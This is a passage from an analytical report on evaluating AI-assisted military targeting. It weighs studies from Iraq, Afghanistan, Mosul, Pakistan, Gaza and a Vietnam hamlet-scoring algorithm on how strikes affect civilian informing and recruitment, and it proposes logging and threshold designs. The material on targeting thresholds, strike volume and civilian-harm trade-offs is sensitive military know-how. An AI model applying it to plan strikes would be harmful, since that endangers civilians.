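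Opinions are easier to collect but are a less direct measure of recruitment. If a strike raised the share of people who sympathise with an armed group from 10% to 20% in a town of 50,000, the group would have 5,000 more sympathisers. It would gain ten recruits if one in 500 of them joined, or 100 if one in 50 did. A survey can estimate the number of new sympathisers, but not the share who will join.

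### Tip-offs in Iraq

Calls to a hotline measure behaviour more directly than opinions do. The Coalition and the Iraqi government ran dozens of hotlines on which people could report insurgents anonymously. The hotlines received more than 5,000 calls a day, but about three-quarters were harassment or death threats.

Shaver and Shapiro's *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2016 working paper, published in a journal in 2021) uses weekly counts of useful tips in each province, read from graphs in declassified military briefings. The data cover 13 of Iraq's 18 provinces from June 2007 to July 2008. Staff judged each tip's value before counting it as useful, which excluded nuisance calls.

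They combined the tips with Iraq Body Count's records of civilians killed during combat. They then related each week's change in tips to the previous week's change in the deaths each side caused, much as Condra and Shapiro had done for attacks.

In their preferred model, each civilian killed by Coalition forces led to about 0.8 fewer tips in the province the following week (95% interval: 0.4 to 1.1 fewer). Each civilian killed by insurgents led to about 0.5 more tips (95% interval: 0.1 to 0.9 more).

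Tips fell after Coalition killings and rose after insurgent killings, which helps rule out the possibility that people saw less because they stayed indoors after any deadly incident. If that were the reason, tips should have fallen whoever did the killing. The response to Coalition killings was larger, which makes sense because giving a tip can be fatal, whereas withholding one is safe, but the difference in size was not statistically significant.

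The effects are modest. A province received 24 useful tips in the median week, but the mean was 212, because a few provinces received far more than the rest. Shaver and Shapiro describe two extra tips as roughly 10% of the weekly mean, but two tips are about 1% of the mean and 8% of the median.

They also call their main estimates lower bounds, which is too strong a claim. In a placebo test that controlled for earlier deaths and fighting but not for earlier tips, each Coalition killing next week was associated with 0.64 fewer tips this week, nearly as large an effect as the main result. That false effect shrank to 0.11 once the model also controlled for earlier tips and for events in the same week. With those controls, the estimate for each of last week's killings was 0.46 fewer tips, still statistically significant. The evidence that Coalition killings reduced informing is good, since the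 result holds when they drop any one province, but a reduction of about half a tip per death is a safer estimate than 0.8.

### What a lost tip is worth

In Afghanistan, researchers could follow tips through to what soldiers did with them. Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025), in *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, used military records of 97,006 reports from civilians and other human sources, and compared 398 districts week by week. After insurgent attacks that harmed civilians, tips increased. One more such attack led to about 0.18 extra tips the next week, so it took five or six attacks to produce one tip. A typical rise in these attacks increased tips by 12%. (The paper's introduction mentions a "fourfold" increase, which doesn't fit its own results.)

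More tips then led to more bombs found, more weapons seized and more arrests. Wright and colleagues write that soldiers found one more roadside bomb for every 12 tips about bombs, but their estimate of 0.041 bombs per tip works out to about one for every 24.

These figures allow a rough check of Condra and Shapiro's view that lost tip-offs were partly responsible for the extra attacks after Coalition forces killed civilians in Iraq. Their larger estimate was about 0.9 extra attacks per typical incident. Such an incident killed two civilians, which by Shaver and Shapiro's main figure would have reduced tips to the Coalition by about 1.5. Even if one bomb was found for every 12 tips, the lost tips would have left only 0.13 bombs unfound, about a seventh of the increase in attacks. Tips may have prevented many more attacks in Iraq, where there were more troops to act on them, and an arrest can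 prevent several attacks. If they didn't, most of the increase must have had another cause.

The data missing from the Afghan study matter more for AI targeting than the data it has. The researchers tried for several years to get the coalition's detailed records of the civilians its own forces had harmed, but failed. As a partial substitute, they used a survey of 86,524 Afghans from 2013 and 2014. About 45% said they would be "very likely" to report a roadside bomb. The share was around nine or ten percentage points lower among those who thought the government's side did too little to avoid harming civilians, and about 11 points higher among those who thought this of the insurgents. But people who already dislike the government may both criticise its conduct and refuse to help it, so harm to civilians may not have caused these gaps.

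An evaluator who uses tip counts to study an AI-assisted campaign should also check how staff sort the calls. In Iraq the military tracked whether a tip led to a capture or a seized weapon. If software supplies a headquarters with hundreds of targets a day, staff may have less time to follow up calls from the public. Fewer tips would then count as useful even if people called as often as before.

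### Indirect questions in Afghanistan

A villager takes a risk by telling a stranger that he supports the Taliban or that he doesn't. The risk is greater if other people are listening, and an average of three others were present at each interview in the Afghan survey used in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013). Some respondents may also expect aid to depend on their answers.

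The researchers asked indirectly, using an endorsement experiment. Interviewers described a proposal, such as reforming the prisons, and asked how strongly the respondent agreed with it. One randomly chosen group heard only the proposal, another heard that it came from the Taliban, and a third heard that it came from "foreign forces", meaning ISAF. The question was otherwise identical, so any difference in the average answers had to come from what people thought of the named side. The researchers needed proposals that both sides had actually backed in public. They found four, which concerned prison reform, elections to district councils, the election commission and an anti-corruption office.

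Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of men whom ISAF had not harmed approve of the unattributed proposal, and 55% approve when told that foreign forces endorse it. Among men whom ISAF had harmed, the figures are 60% and 40%. The endorsement lowers approval by five points in the first group and 20 in the second, so support for ISAF, measured without asking anyone's opinion of it directly, is 15 points lower among the men it harmed.

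The survey reached 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mostly Pashtun provinces in January and February 2011. According to the 2011 working paper, men who reported harm by ISAF supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Men who reported harm by the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less, and their support for ISAF was no higher. The researchers' 2014 summary for LSE describes the loss of support for ISAF as "sharp".

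They attribute the asymmetry to group loyalty. People tend to excuse harm by their own side as forced by circumstances, and to see harm by outsiders as proof of what outsiders are like. If that is right, a foreign air force can't expect to gain support when its enemy also kills civilians.

The experiment randomized which version of the question each man heard, but not who suffered harm, which the respondents reported themselves. Soldiers were probably more likely to raid the homes of families with Taliban connections, and those families would also have liked ISAF less beforehand. A man who hated ISAF might also blame it for an explosion of uncertain origin. The survey left out women, cities and the rest of the country, so it can't establish how Afghans in general reacted.

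### The two halves of Mosul

The battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017 made it possible to compare people who had lived through different styles of attack. The Tigris divides the city, and Iraqi forces and the US-led coalition took the east first, with elite troops clearing it house by house under fairly strict limits on air strikes. Those troops suffered so many casualties that the less disciplined Federal Police led the attack on the west. By then, lower-ranking commanders could call in air strikes faster and with less oversight. The attackers also used more artillery and unguided weapons in the west, and their aim had changed from wearing Islamic State down to annihilating it.

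For *Civilian Harm and Military Legitimacy* (2025), Krick, Petkun and Revkin surveyed 1,458 residents in March 2018, about eight months after the battle. They asked how likely three Iraqi forces were to kill innocent civilians in future, on a four-point scale from very likely to very unlikely, and averaged the answers. They treated a higher score as a sign of greater legitimacy.

The average score was 3.75 in the east and 3.54 in the west. After adjusting for differences between residents and neighbourhoods, the gap was 0.17 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Scores were high on both sides of the river, so people in the west were mostly a little less sure that the forces would spare civilians, rather than convinced that the forces would kill civilians.

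Krick and colleagues then tested whether the greater destruction in the west explained the gap. They removed the estimated effect of damage to a respondent's home and of deaths or injuries in the household, using both satellite images and people's own reports. The gap hardly changed, staying between 0.15 and 0.17 points. They take this result, together with their interviews, as evidence that people judge an army by how and why it fights as well as by what it did to them personally.

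The answers could also be explained without any moral judgement. The forces had killed more civilians in the west, and residents knew this even if their own families had escaped. Those who expected the same police to kill civilians next time may simply have been making a sensible forecast. The question measures that expectation directly, but views on legitimacy have to be inferred from it, and it does not measure recruitment.

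The comparison also depends on the two halves of the city having been alike before the battle. They were similar on most measures, though people in the west were less likely to have an income that covered their expenses. The main estimate uses about 960 of the 1,458 respondents, partly because it excludes people who were elsewhere during the battle. The survey did not include people who fled and had not returned by March 2018. If they were the angriest, the true gap is larger. Residents were asked directly about the forces that now controlled their city, and may have been reluctant to criticise them.

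Faster approval with less oversight is the part of the Mosul change that most resembles AI-assisted targeting. But it came at the same time as different troops, heavier weapons and a harsher aim, so the survey can't show how much of the 0.17 points was due to the approval change.

### Asking about drones in Pakistan

The political scientist Aqil Shah disputes the idea that drone strikes drive recruitment. For a 2018 study that he summarises in *Drone Blowback*, he interviewed 167 well-informed adults from North Waziristan, the district of Pakistan that the CIA struck most. Most knew, or knew of, somebody in their clan or village with links to militants, but none believed that the person had joined because a drone had killed a relative. They instead blamed Taliban coercion and the Pakistani state's repression and sponsorship of militants.

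Shah also used a 2017 police survey of 500 detained terrorists in Sindh, in southern Pakistan. When asked what finally drew them to join a group, 41% cited unemployment or money, 40% religion and 16% psychological issues. Of the 16 counterterrorism officers he interviewed, 14 thought that militancy had led to the drone strikes rather than the reverse.

Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, praises Shah for seeking out people the debate had ignored, but argues that he claims too much. Shah interviewed displaced people he could reach, not a random sample. They included maliks, local leaders whom the Taliban were murdering by the hundred as suspected spies, and who therefore had good reason to welcome strikes that killed the Taliban. According to Dawn's *Why drone blowback in Pakistan is a myth*, 79% of his first 147 interviewees endorsed drones, whereas Butt cites four polls of the tribal areas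 from 2010 to 2017 in which between 59% and 76% of respondents opposed them.

Even so, the interviews provide some evidence, because none of the 167 people named a case. Suppose drones had produced 400 recruits in a district of roughly half a million people. Someone who knew 500 residents would know 0.4 of those recruits on average, so 167 such people from different circles would know about 67 between them and should have mentioned at least a few. If there had been only 40 recruits, the interviewees would have known about seven, and could easily have missed or misread their motives. Shah's interviews are therefore reasonable evidence against mass recruitment of bereaved relatives in the struck district, but weak evidence against recruitment on a small scale.

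The police survey is less useful. We can learn little from the finding that 41% of detainees joined for economic reasons without knowing how many equally poor men did not join. Asked separately why they first thought violence was justified, 41% cited Western opposition to Islam. News of drone strikes may have contributed to that belief, but the survey's categories are too broad to show whether it did.

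Shah and Butt also disagree about what they are measuring. As Butt reads him, Shah accepts that strikes have backfired only if they create more militants than they remove (R greater than K in the insurgent sum). Butt counts any R above zero as a harm, even if it is one worth accepting. He adds that recruits may not act for years, so researchers can't tell from today's attacks how many people today's strikes have radicalised.

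### How many people Hamas recruited

In a speech on 14 January 2025, US secretary of state Antony Blinken said that by American assessment Hamas had "recruited almost as many new militants as it has lost". He was arguing that Israel could not defeat Hamas by force alone and needed a plan for governing Gaza after the war. Ten days later, Reuters quoted two congressional sources briefed on US intelligence, who put the number of recruits since the war began at 10,000 to 15,000 and said a similar number of fighters had died. Many of the recruits were young and untrained, and Hamas was using them for simple security tasks.

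Blinken gave no number and no method. The word "assessment" suggests an intelligence judgement, which may combine intercepted messages, informants and guesswork. One common way to estimate recruits is to rearrange the insurgent sum, leaving out people who quit:

R = F1 − F0 + K

If Hamas had 25,000 fighters before the war and 23,000 after losing 12,000, it must have recruited 10,000. But any error in the number killed causes an equal error in the number recruited. If 4,000 of those 12,000 dead were civilians, Hamas lost 8,000 fighters and recruited 6,000. Whether US analysts estimated recruitment this way is not public. If they did, and relied on Israeli counts of dead fighters, then software that wrongly marked civilians as fighters could have inflated the estimates of both fighters killed and fighters recruited.

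Even if the estimate is right, not all of those recruits joined because of strikes. Hamas recruited before the war and would have kept recruiting without them. As its members died, it also needed more replacements and may have accepted men it would earlier have turned away. Others may have joined for pay or food as Gaza's economy collapsed, or out of anger at the ground invasion, the siege or the loss of a home. The bombing contributed to several of these conditions, but no published figure separates their effects. Strikes that Lavender or Gospel suggested would account for fewer recruits than the bombing as a whole.

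To narrow this down, a researcher would need to know when recruits joined and where they had lived, and compare heavily bombed neighbourhoods with others. Displacement would make even that comparison difficult, because most people in Gaza moved several times and saw more than one neighbourhood bombed.

### Whether it matters that a machine chose

Targeting software could also change how people react to the same strike. If civilians care how and why an army fights, as Krick and colleagues believe, they might care that software picked the house. They could see the strike as an accident caused by the machine and be less angry than if an officer had singled them out. Or they could take it as a sign that nobody thought their lives worth an officer's time. The Afghan survey suggests that people might instead blame the foreign army and care little about what tool it used to pick the target.

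The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues asked survey participants to judge an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot who had to decide whether to strike a terrorist compound and risk killing a child. Most participants who were willing to judge the machines held them to the same standard as the pilot, but they distributed blame differently. The study shows that the kind of decision-maker can affect blame, but participants were responding to a hypothetical strike, so their answers don't show what a bereaved family would do.

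An evaluator could adapt the Afghan method for people who have lived through air strikes. Interviewers would describe the same strike to everyone, but tell a random third that an officer chose the target, another third that software proposed it and an officer approved it, and the rest nothing about who chose it. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference as large as the one in Mosul would take about 220 people in each group, and indirect questions would require more. The interviewers would also have to consider whether describing a strike harms survivors.

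Most families never learn how an army chose its target, so any reaction to the software probably depends on news reports. In Gaza, any such reaction should have come after the reports about Lavender in April 2024, rather than when the strikes began six months earlier.

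## Isolating what the AI system contributed

Nearly all the studies described so far estimate the effects of strikes. Judging the software requires comparing a campaign that used it with the one the same air force would have run without it, and that comparison can give the opposite answer.

Suppose analysts working without the software would find 100 targets in a season. Strikes on those targets would prevent 50 attacks, but five of the strikes would harm civilians and each of those five would lead to one extra attack, leaving 45 fewer attacks than with no bombing. With the software, the air force hits the same 100 targets and 300 minor ones, which prevent only six more attacks. Twelve of the 400 strikes harm civilians, so the net result is 50 + 6 − 12 = 44 fewer attacks. A researcher who compared this campaign with no bombing would correctly conclude that it reduced violence. But the software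 made the result slightly worse, with one more attack, seven more strikes that harm civilians and 300 more strikes to pay for.

Software can change a campaign in several ways at once. It produces targets faster, so there may be more strikes. It may favour different kinds of target and make different mistakes. Faster approval can let forces hit a missile launcher before it moves, but it leaves less time to notice that a family has come home. Reviewers may trust the software too readily, or distrust it and check its targets more carefully. In Iran, the software apparently did more than speed up targeting. According to the Arms Control Association, senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

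### More strikes with fewer mistakes

In that example, strikes rose from 100 to 400 while the share that harmed civilians fell from 5% to 3%. The number of harmful strikes under each combination is:

| | 5% harm civilians | 3% harm civilians |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strikes | 5 | 3 |
| 400 strikes | 20 | 12 |

Greater accuracy alone would have reduced harmful strikes from five to three, while greater volume alone would have raised them to 20. Together the changes raised them to 12, because the gain in accuracy was too small to offset four times as many strikes. With 3% of strikes harming civilians, the air force could have carried out about 167 strikes before reaching the analysts' total of five harmful ones.

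The amount of the increase of seven harmful strikes that we attribute to each change depends on which change we count first. If we count accuracy first, it removes two harmful strikes, and the extra volume then adds nine. If we count volume first, it adds 15, and accuracy then removes eight. Both calculations are correct, so a company selling the software could say that its accuracy prevented eight harmful strikes, and a critic could say two. Averaging the two orders gives five prevented by accuracy and 12 added by volume, but using the average is only a convention. It is better to publish all four numbers from the two calculations.

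A lower error rate may also come from choosing easier targets. Say that half of the analysts' 100 strikes were in open country, where 2% harmed civilians, and half were in towns, where 8% did. That gives one harmful strike in the country and four in the towns. The software's 400 strikes include 300 in open country, still at 2%, and 100 in towns at 6%, for six harmful strikes in each. If the analysts had struck the same mix of places, their error rate would have been 3.5%. So 1.5 points of the two-point improvement came from bombing fewer towns, and only half a point came from making fewer mistakes there. (Taking the changes in the other order gives one point each.)

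The opposite can happen too. With the same 2% and 6% error rates, a program that made 80% of its strikes in towns would harm civilians in 5.2% of all its strikes. That overall rate is worse than the analysts', although the program is at least as accurate as they are in both kinds of place. An evaluator therefore needs error rates for each type of target.

A change in the number of strikes is the hardest change to attribute to AI, because nobody knows how many strikes an air force would have carried out without the software. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines people finding 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finding 50 a day, more than 180 times as many. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the law permits but doesn't require attacks on lawful targets, and that armies have held back partly because they couldn't attack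 everything. Software that removes this limit could let armies cause far more destruction without breaking any rule.

Shereshevsky describes this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would bomb much less without such systems. A government determined to hit 400 targets might push its analysts to find them anyway. If the rush raised their error rate to 7%, 28 strikes would harm civilians, 16 more than the 12 with the software. If the government would otherwise have carried out only 100 strikes, the software would instead add seven strikes that harm civilians. Whether the software reduces harm therefore depends on what the government would have done without it, which researchers can't determine from evidence about the software.

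### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Lawyers and ethicists often assume that people approving targets will defer to the machine. Shereshevsky thinks they have repeated this so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence from targeting. Research on other kinds of decisions has also found algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine when the stakes are high.

He, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested this in an experiment. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

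The experiment is a good reason not to treat automation bias as certain, but Shereshevsky warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. An officer who has approved hundreds of the software's nominations without a visible mistake may trust it more than someone using it for the first time. Detail could help reviewers spot errors, but it could also make a wrong nomination more convincing.

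Approval rates also don't show how well reviewers tell wrong targets from correct ones. Suppose a program nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Careful reviewers reject 60% of the wrong targets and 10% of the correct ones. Trusting reviewers reject 20% of the wrong targets and 2% of the correct ones. A third team dislikes the software and can't tell the two groups apart, so it rejects 30% of each.

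| Reviewers | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| Trusting | 80 | 882 | 8.3% |
| Suspicious of everything | 70 | 630 | 10% |

The suspicious team shows no automation bias, and its distrust leads it to approve the fewest strikes, but its approvals have the highest error rate. A military could compare teams in exercises run at a realistic pace by mixing old cases with known answers into the queue and counting how many of the wrong cases each team rejects.

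### An algorithm that graded Vietnamese hamlets

The closest precedent for evaluating an AI targeting system comes from the Vietnam War. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began grading the security of hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). American district advisers at first chose the grades by impression, but two studies in 1968 showed that their grades did not always match conditions. The United States then hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective system. From July 1969, advisers answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade. Military planners considered the grade, among other factors, when they allocated each week's preplanned bombing missions.

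The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin realised that the program's rounding had created something close to an experiment. In *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*, they describe how it worked:

1. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started by treating all five grades as equally likely and then updated the probabilities with each answer, using Bayes' rule. An answer that was typical of secure hamlets made an A more likely.
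2. It turned the probabilities into a score, with five points for an A and one for an E. A hamlet with a 50% chance of being an A, 40% of being a B and 10% of being a C would score 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 4.4.
3. It rounded each score to a whole number, so 4.4999 became 4 and 4.5001 became 5.
4. It combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down.

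In a simplified version with two groups of questions, a hamlet scoring 4.7 and 4.49 has its scores rounded to 5 and 4 and gets a B. A hamlet scoring 4.7 and 4.5 gets two 5s and an A. The two hamlets are nearly the same, but planners saw only the letter grades.

The underlying probabilities were also rough. For one group of questions, the designers surveyed field officers about how likely each answer was in a secure or insecure hamlet. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers dropped the most extreme replies and averaged the rest.

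Dell and Querubin found that hamlets just below a cut-off were significantly more likely than those just above one to come under fire from aircraft or artillery in the following quarter. They used a hamlet's side of the cut-off as an instrument for bombing, much as others had used wind. They included each hamlet only the first time it came near a cut-off, because bombing could have affected whether it came near one again.

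The comparison is fair only if the two groups of hamlets were otherwise alike and the grade affected them only through bombing. The groups were similar before they received their grades, and Dell and Querubin found no evidence that commanders used the grades systematically to place ground or naval troops. The most convincing check is a 1969 pilot in which the computer calculated grades but nobody distributed them. If hamlets just below a cut-off had been going to do worse anyway, they should also have done worse during the pilot, but they did not.

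Dell and Querubin report the effects of going from no bombing to the average amount in their sample:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27, compared with an average of 38% |
| Viet Cong political branch is active | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | −16 |
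| Residents take part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

The guerrilla squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village, so the first result is closer to a measure of recruitment than any count of attacks. Advisers working for the American side supplied the answers used to produce both the grades and many of these outcomes, but opinion surveys and separate military records showed similar patterns. The researchers also found little effect on nearby villages, although mobile units may still have moved their attacks elsewhere, as the other study of Vietnam suggests.

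These estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed only because of the rounding. Planners with detailed intelligence on a valuable target would have bombed it whatever its grade. Dell and Querubin therefore think their results are most relevant where an air war speeds up faster than intelligence can, a common worry about software that produces targets by the hundred. The effects of modern strikes should differ in size, however, because half the bombs from a common American aircraft in the Vietnam War landed more than 447 feet (136 metres) from the target, and US forces dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every person in South Vietnam.

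The study also doesn't compare the algorithm with the officers' own judgement, so it can't show whether the military would have done better without the program. It does show what happened when planners bombed borderline hamlets, which helps in deciding where to set a threshold.

### When a score affects the next score

In Vietnam, bombing made a hamlet less secure. The advisers' next answers reflected this, which lowered the hamlet's score and made it more likely to be bombed again. Two nearly identical hamlets, one at 4.49 and the other at 4.51, could therefore have fared very differently in the war. This feedback also explains why Dell and Querubin found that a hamlet's grade in one quarter strongly predicted bombing until the American withdrawal.

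A feedback loop can make a bad algorithm look accurate. If an analyst in 1971 had checked the grades by looking at the same hamlets a year later, he or she would have found those just below the cut-off less secure than those just above. The bombing would have produced much of this difference, but the analyst might have concluded that the program could detect slight differences in risk.

Modern targeting software could have the same problem if its developers retrain it on data collected after strikes it helped to target. After a strike, mourners gather, frightened people change phones and families drive away at night. A program that treats gatherings, new phones and night driving as signs of militancy would flag the neighbourhood again. Developers could detect this by checking the program's predictions separately in places that nobody has struck. If it predicts violence well only where strikes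 followed, some of its accuracy may come from the effects of those strikes.

### What a modern system would have to log

Researchers can study the Vietnamese grades partly because of a lawsuit. The data would probably have been destroyed, but a court case involving IBM led to a subpoena for the computer tapes. The computer never saved the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin rebuilt them from the answers on the tapes and the probability tables, which they found in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair in Washington. Rebuilding the scores of a modern program would require the exact model and all the data it used that day. Saving the scores at the time is much easier. For each possible target, the log would need:

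- The raw score, before any rounding or conversion to a label such as "high confidence".
- The decision threshold in force at that moment.
- The version of the model, and the date of each piece of data it used.
- Every human change, such as a new aim point, a different weapon or a delay.
- Rejected nominations, and possible targets that scored just below the threshold.

The last item supplies the comparison group. Suppose a program's threshold is 0.80, and an evaluator has 1,000 sites that scored just above it and 1,000 that scored just below. Commanders struck 60% of the first group. They also struck 20% of the second, after finding those sites by other means. Over the next three months, attacks near each site averaged 2.2 in the first group and 2.0 in the second. The first group had 0.4 more strikes and 0.2 more attacks per site, so each strike led to about 0.5 extra attacks. The evaluator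 can't do this calculation if the log contains only the sites that commanders struck.

The comparison fails if staff can deliberately raise a target's score past the threshold. An analyst who is sure about a building might keep adding old reports until its score reaches 0.80. The sites just above the threshold would then include more of the ones that analysts worried about. An unusually large number of scores just above 0.80 would be a sign of this.

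It also fails if anything other than strikes changes at the threshold. Extra drone surveillance of the sites above 0.80, for example, would inflate their attack counts. If commanders ignore the threshold, the two groups will have similar numbers of strikes, so comparing them won't reveal the strikes' effects. In a dense campaign, a site just below the threshold may be next door to one just above it, so the same strike affects both neighbourhoods.

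Even a perfect threshold study wouldn't show how the campaign would have gone without the software. The 1969 pilot suggests a way to test this. In randomly chosen districts, the program would run and store its nominations without showing them to anyone, while analysts chose targets in the usual way. The evaluator would compare strikes, civilian harm and later attacks in these districts with those in districts where staff could see the program's output. This would measure the combined effect of volume, selection, errors, speed and review. People would still choose every target, so this design is easier to defend than bombing at random.

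Commanders who believe the software protects their troops would probably resist a trial that hides it from some of those troops. Analysts who have used it for years may work worse without it than analysts did before it existed, which would make the software look better than it is. The best time for a trial of Maven has probably passed because it is already so widely used, but that isn't true of a new version or feature.

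### Near certainty as a change of threshold

Governments can also change a threshold by changing the rules people follow. Under President George W. Bush, US drone strikes required "reasonable certainty", a standard that allowed some civilian casualties. President Barack Obama adopted a stricter rule for places outside declared war zones, such as Pakistan. Officials had to show that the target posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and that capture was not feasible. They also needed near certainty that they had identified the right target and that no civilians would be harmed.

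In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) estimated the policy's effect in Pakistan, using the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of strikes and deaths. Obama announced the policy in May 2013, but the researchers, who interviewed officials responsible for carrying it out, say it had taken effect 18 to 30 months earlier. They compared civilian casualties before and after a cut-off about two years before the speech, using the date where the Vietnam study used the score.

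They estimate that the stricter rule led to 12 fewer civilian deaths a month, or two fewer casualties per strike. They also simulated what would have happened without the change, and estimate that it prevented 320 civilian casualties in total. They write in the abstract that strikes came to kill only the intended targets, but in the text they make the more plausible claim that this was "increasingly" the case.

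A date is a weaker cut-off than a rounding rule. Hamlets with scores of 4.49 and 4.51 existed at the same time, whereas anything else that changed in Pakistan around 2011 could have affected the casualties. The CIA's campaign had already peaked in 2010. The interviews also only narrow the start of the policy to a year-long window, and a researcher who searches that window for a break is more likely to find one by chance. These problems make the estimate of 320 uncertain, though requiring more certainty plausibly reduced deaths.

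The monthly figure reflects both fewer strikes and fewer casualties per strike. The reduction of two casualties per strike is more useful for judging accuracy, although it can still reflect a choice of easier targets. Raman and colleagues measured only direct harm, so their estimates don't show whether the stricter rule reduced recruitment, or how many attacks came from people the CIA would have killed under the old rule.

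Applying such a rule to software requires checking its scores against real cases, because a threshold of 0.95 means 95% certainty only if 95% of the targets that score 0.95 turn out to be correct. A program can also assign a high probability that a man is a commander without having any information about whether there are children in the next room. Obama's rule set separate conditions for identity and civilian presence, so a targeting system would need a separate threshold for each.

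Shereshevsky and Shany have suggested a related legal limit, under which a strike assisted by a decision-support system would be presumed unlawful if civilian harm exceeded a fixed number. This would give evaluators another cut-off to study, but if the limit were 10 deaths, staff might be tempted to lower an estimate of 11 to 10.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children. It attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts put the deaths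 at 168 or more.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which showed that the building had been inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Air Force Times reports that a Reuters investigation found the school had its own website by the time of the strike.

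Accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry come from officials speaking to reporters. In March, sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to the US military and that an intelligence error was probably the cause. Investigators also examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, according to The New York Times (2026). Their findings reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. By 23 October the Pentagon had not published the findings, so there was no official account of what the software contributed.

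An outdated record is therefore the most likely starting point, but people disagree about who or what is to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who hold people responsible. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that if old data went into the system, somebody failed to configure it properly, because such platforms can flag old data and prompt users to check newer images. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) considers it too narrow to ask only whether an AI system mistook a school for a base, since software can also amplify an error it did not create.

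These explanations can all be true. Suppose that correcting the record, adding an automatic warning about its age, or having a reviewer look at a recent image would have prevented the strike on its own. Each of the three failures is then fully responsible, in the sense that the strike would not have happened without it, and the shares of blame add up to 300%. As with volume and accuracy, any division into shares that add up to 100% depends on a convention.

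If analysts working without the software would have used the same record and approved the same target, the software made no difference to this strike. But the tenfold increase in first-day targets that CSIS described may have reduced the time available to check each one. A hypothetical team of 20 reviewers working 12 hours each would have 144 minutes per target for 100 targets, but about 14 minutes per target for 1,000. More targets also mean more chances to use a bad record. If one record in 200 is dangerously out of date, 100 strikes would rely on an average of 0.5 such records, and 1,000 strikes would rely on an average of five.

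To determine what the software contributed to the Minab strike, investigators would need to know whether it nominated the site, what date was on the record, whether a warning appeared and what the reviewer opened before approving the site. With that information they could explain one strike, but they still couldn't tell whether the software makes such disasters more common. Suppose analysts alone would make a mistake of this kind once in 10,000 strikes, and analysts with software once in 5,000. Over the campaign's 13,500 strikes, we would expect 1.35 such mistakes without the software and 2.7 with it. The chance of exactly one would be about 35% without the software and 18% with it, so a single disaster is weak evidence either way.

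Outdated records that reviewers catch in time should be much more common than destroyed schools. If a log included rejected nominations, an evaluator could count these records and compare how often reviewers catch them when there are 100 targets a day and when there are 1,000.

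## Checking whether compensation and aid reduce the later effects

After a strike harms civilians, the military responsible may apologise, pay the family, treat the injured or do nothing. An evaluator who ignores this response can mistake its effects for those of the targeting software. Suppose a strike that harms civilians leads to two later attacks if nobody compensates the family and one if somebody does. A command that pays after 80% of such strikes will see an average of 1.2 attacks per strike, and a command that pays after 10% will see 1.9. If each command uses its own targeting program, the second command's program will look far worse even if both make the same mistakes.

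### Forms of redress

In October 2015 a US gunship fired about 211 shells at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-held building 400 metres away. The coalition at first denied that the hospital had been the target, then admitted the error. President Obama phoned the head of the medical charity that ran the hospital to apologise, and offered $5.7 million towards rebuilding it. The military made more than 170 payments, at $6,000 for a death and $3,000 for a serious injury. Gregory (2019) recounts the case in *The costs of war*, a history of such payments.

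Different forms of redress could affect later violence in different ways. People learn from an acknowledgement who carried out the strike and whether it was a mistake, which may reduce their anger, or increase it if they had blamed the other side. If a family has lost its earner, money may leave a son with less need for an armed group's wages. Medical care can keep an injured parent working. Rebuilding is visible to a whole village and may persuade people to stay, but it also gives insurgents something to attack. Any of these can bring residents into contact with soldiers or officials, which makes it easier to pass on tips but puts residents in more danger if insurgents see them doing so.

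People often receive two forms of redress at once, so their effects are hard to separate. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Addresses Iraqis' Losses With Payments* describes an Iraqi driver whose car an American armoured vehicle had overturned. A military policeman righted the car and apologised, and the driver received cash a month after he filed a claim. He told a reporter that he was gratified by the response, but his account doesn't show whether the apology alone would have satisfied him.

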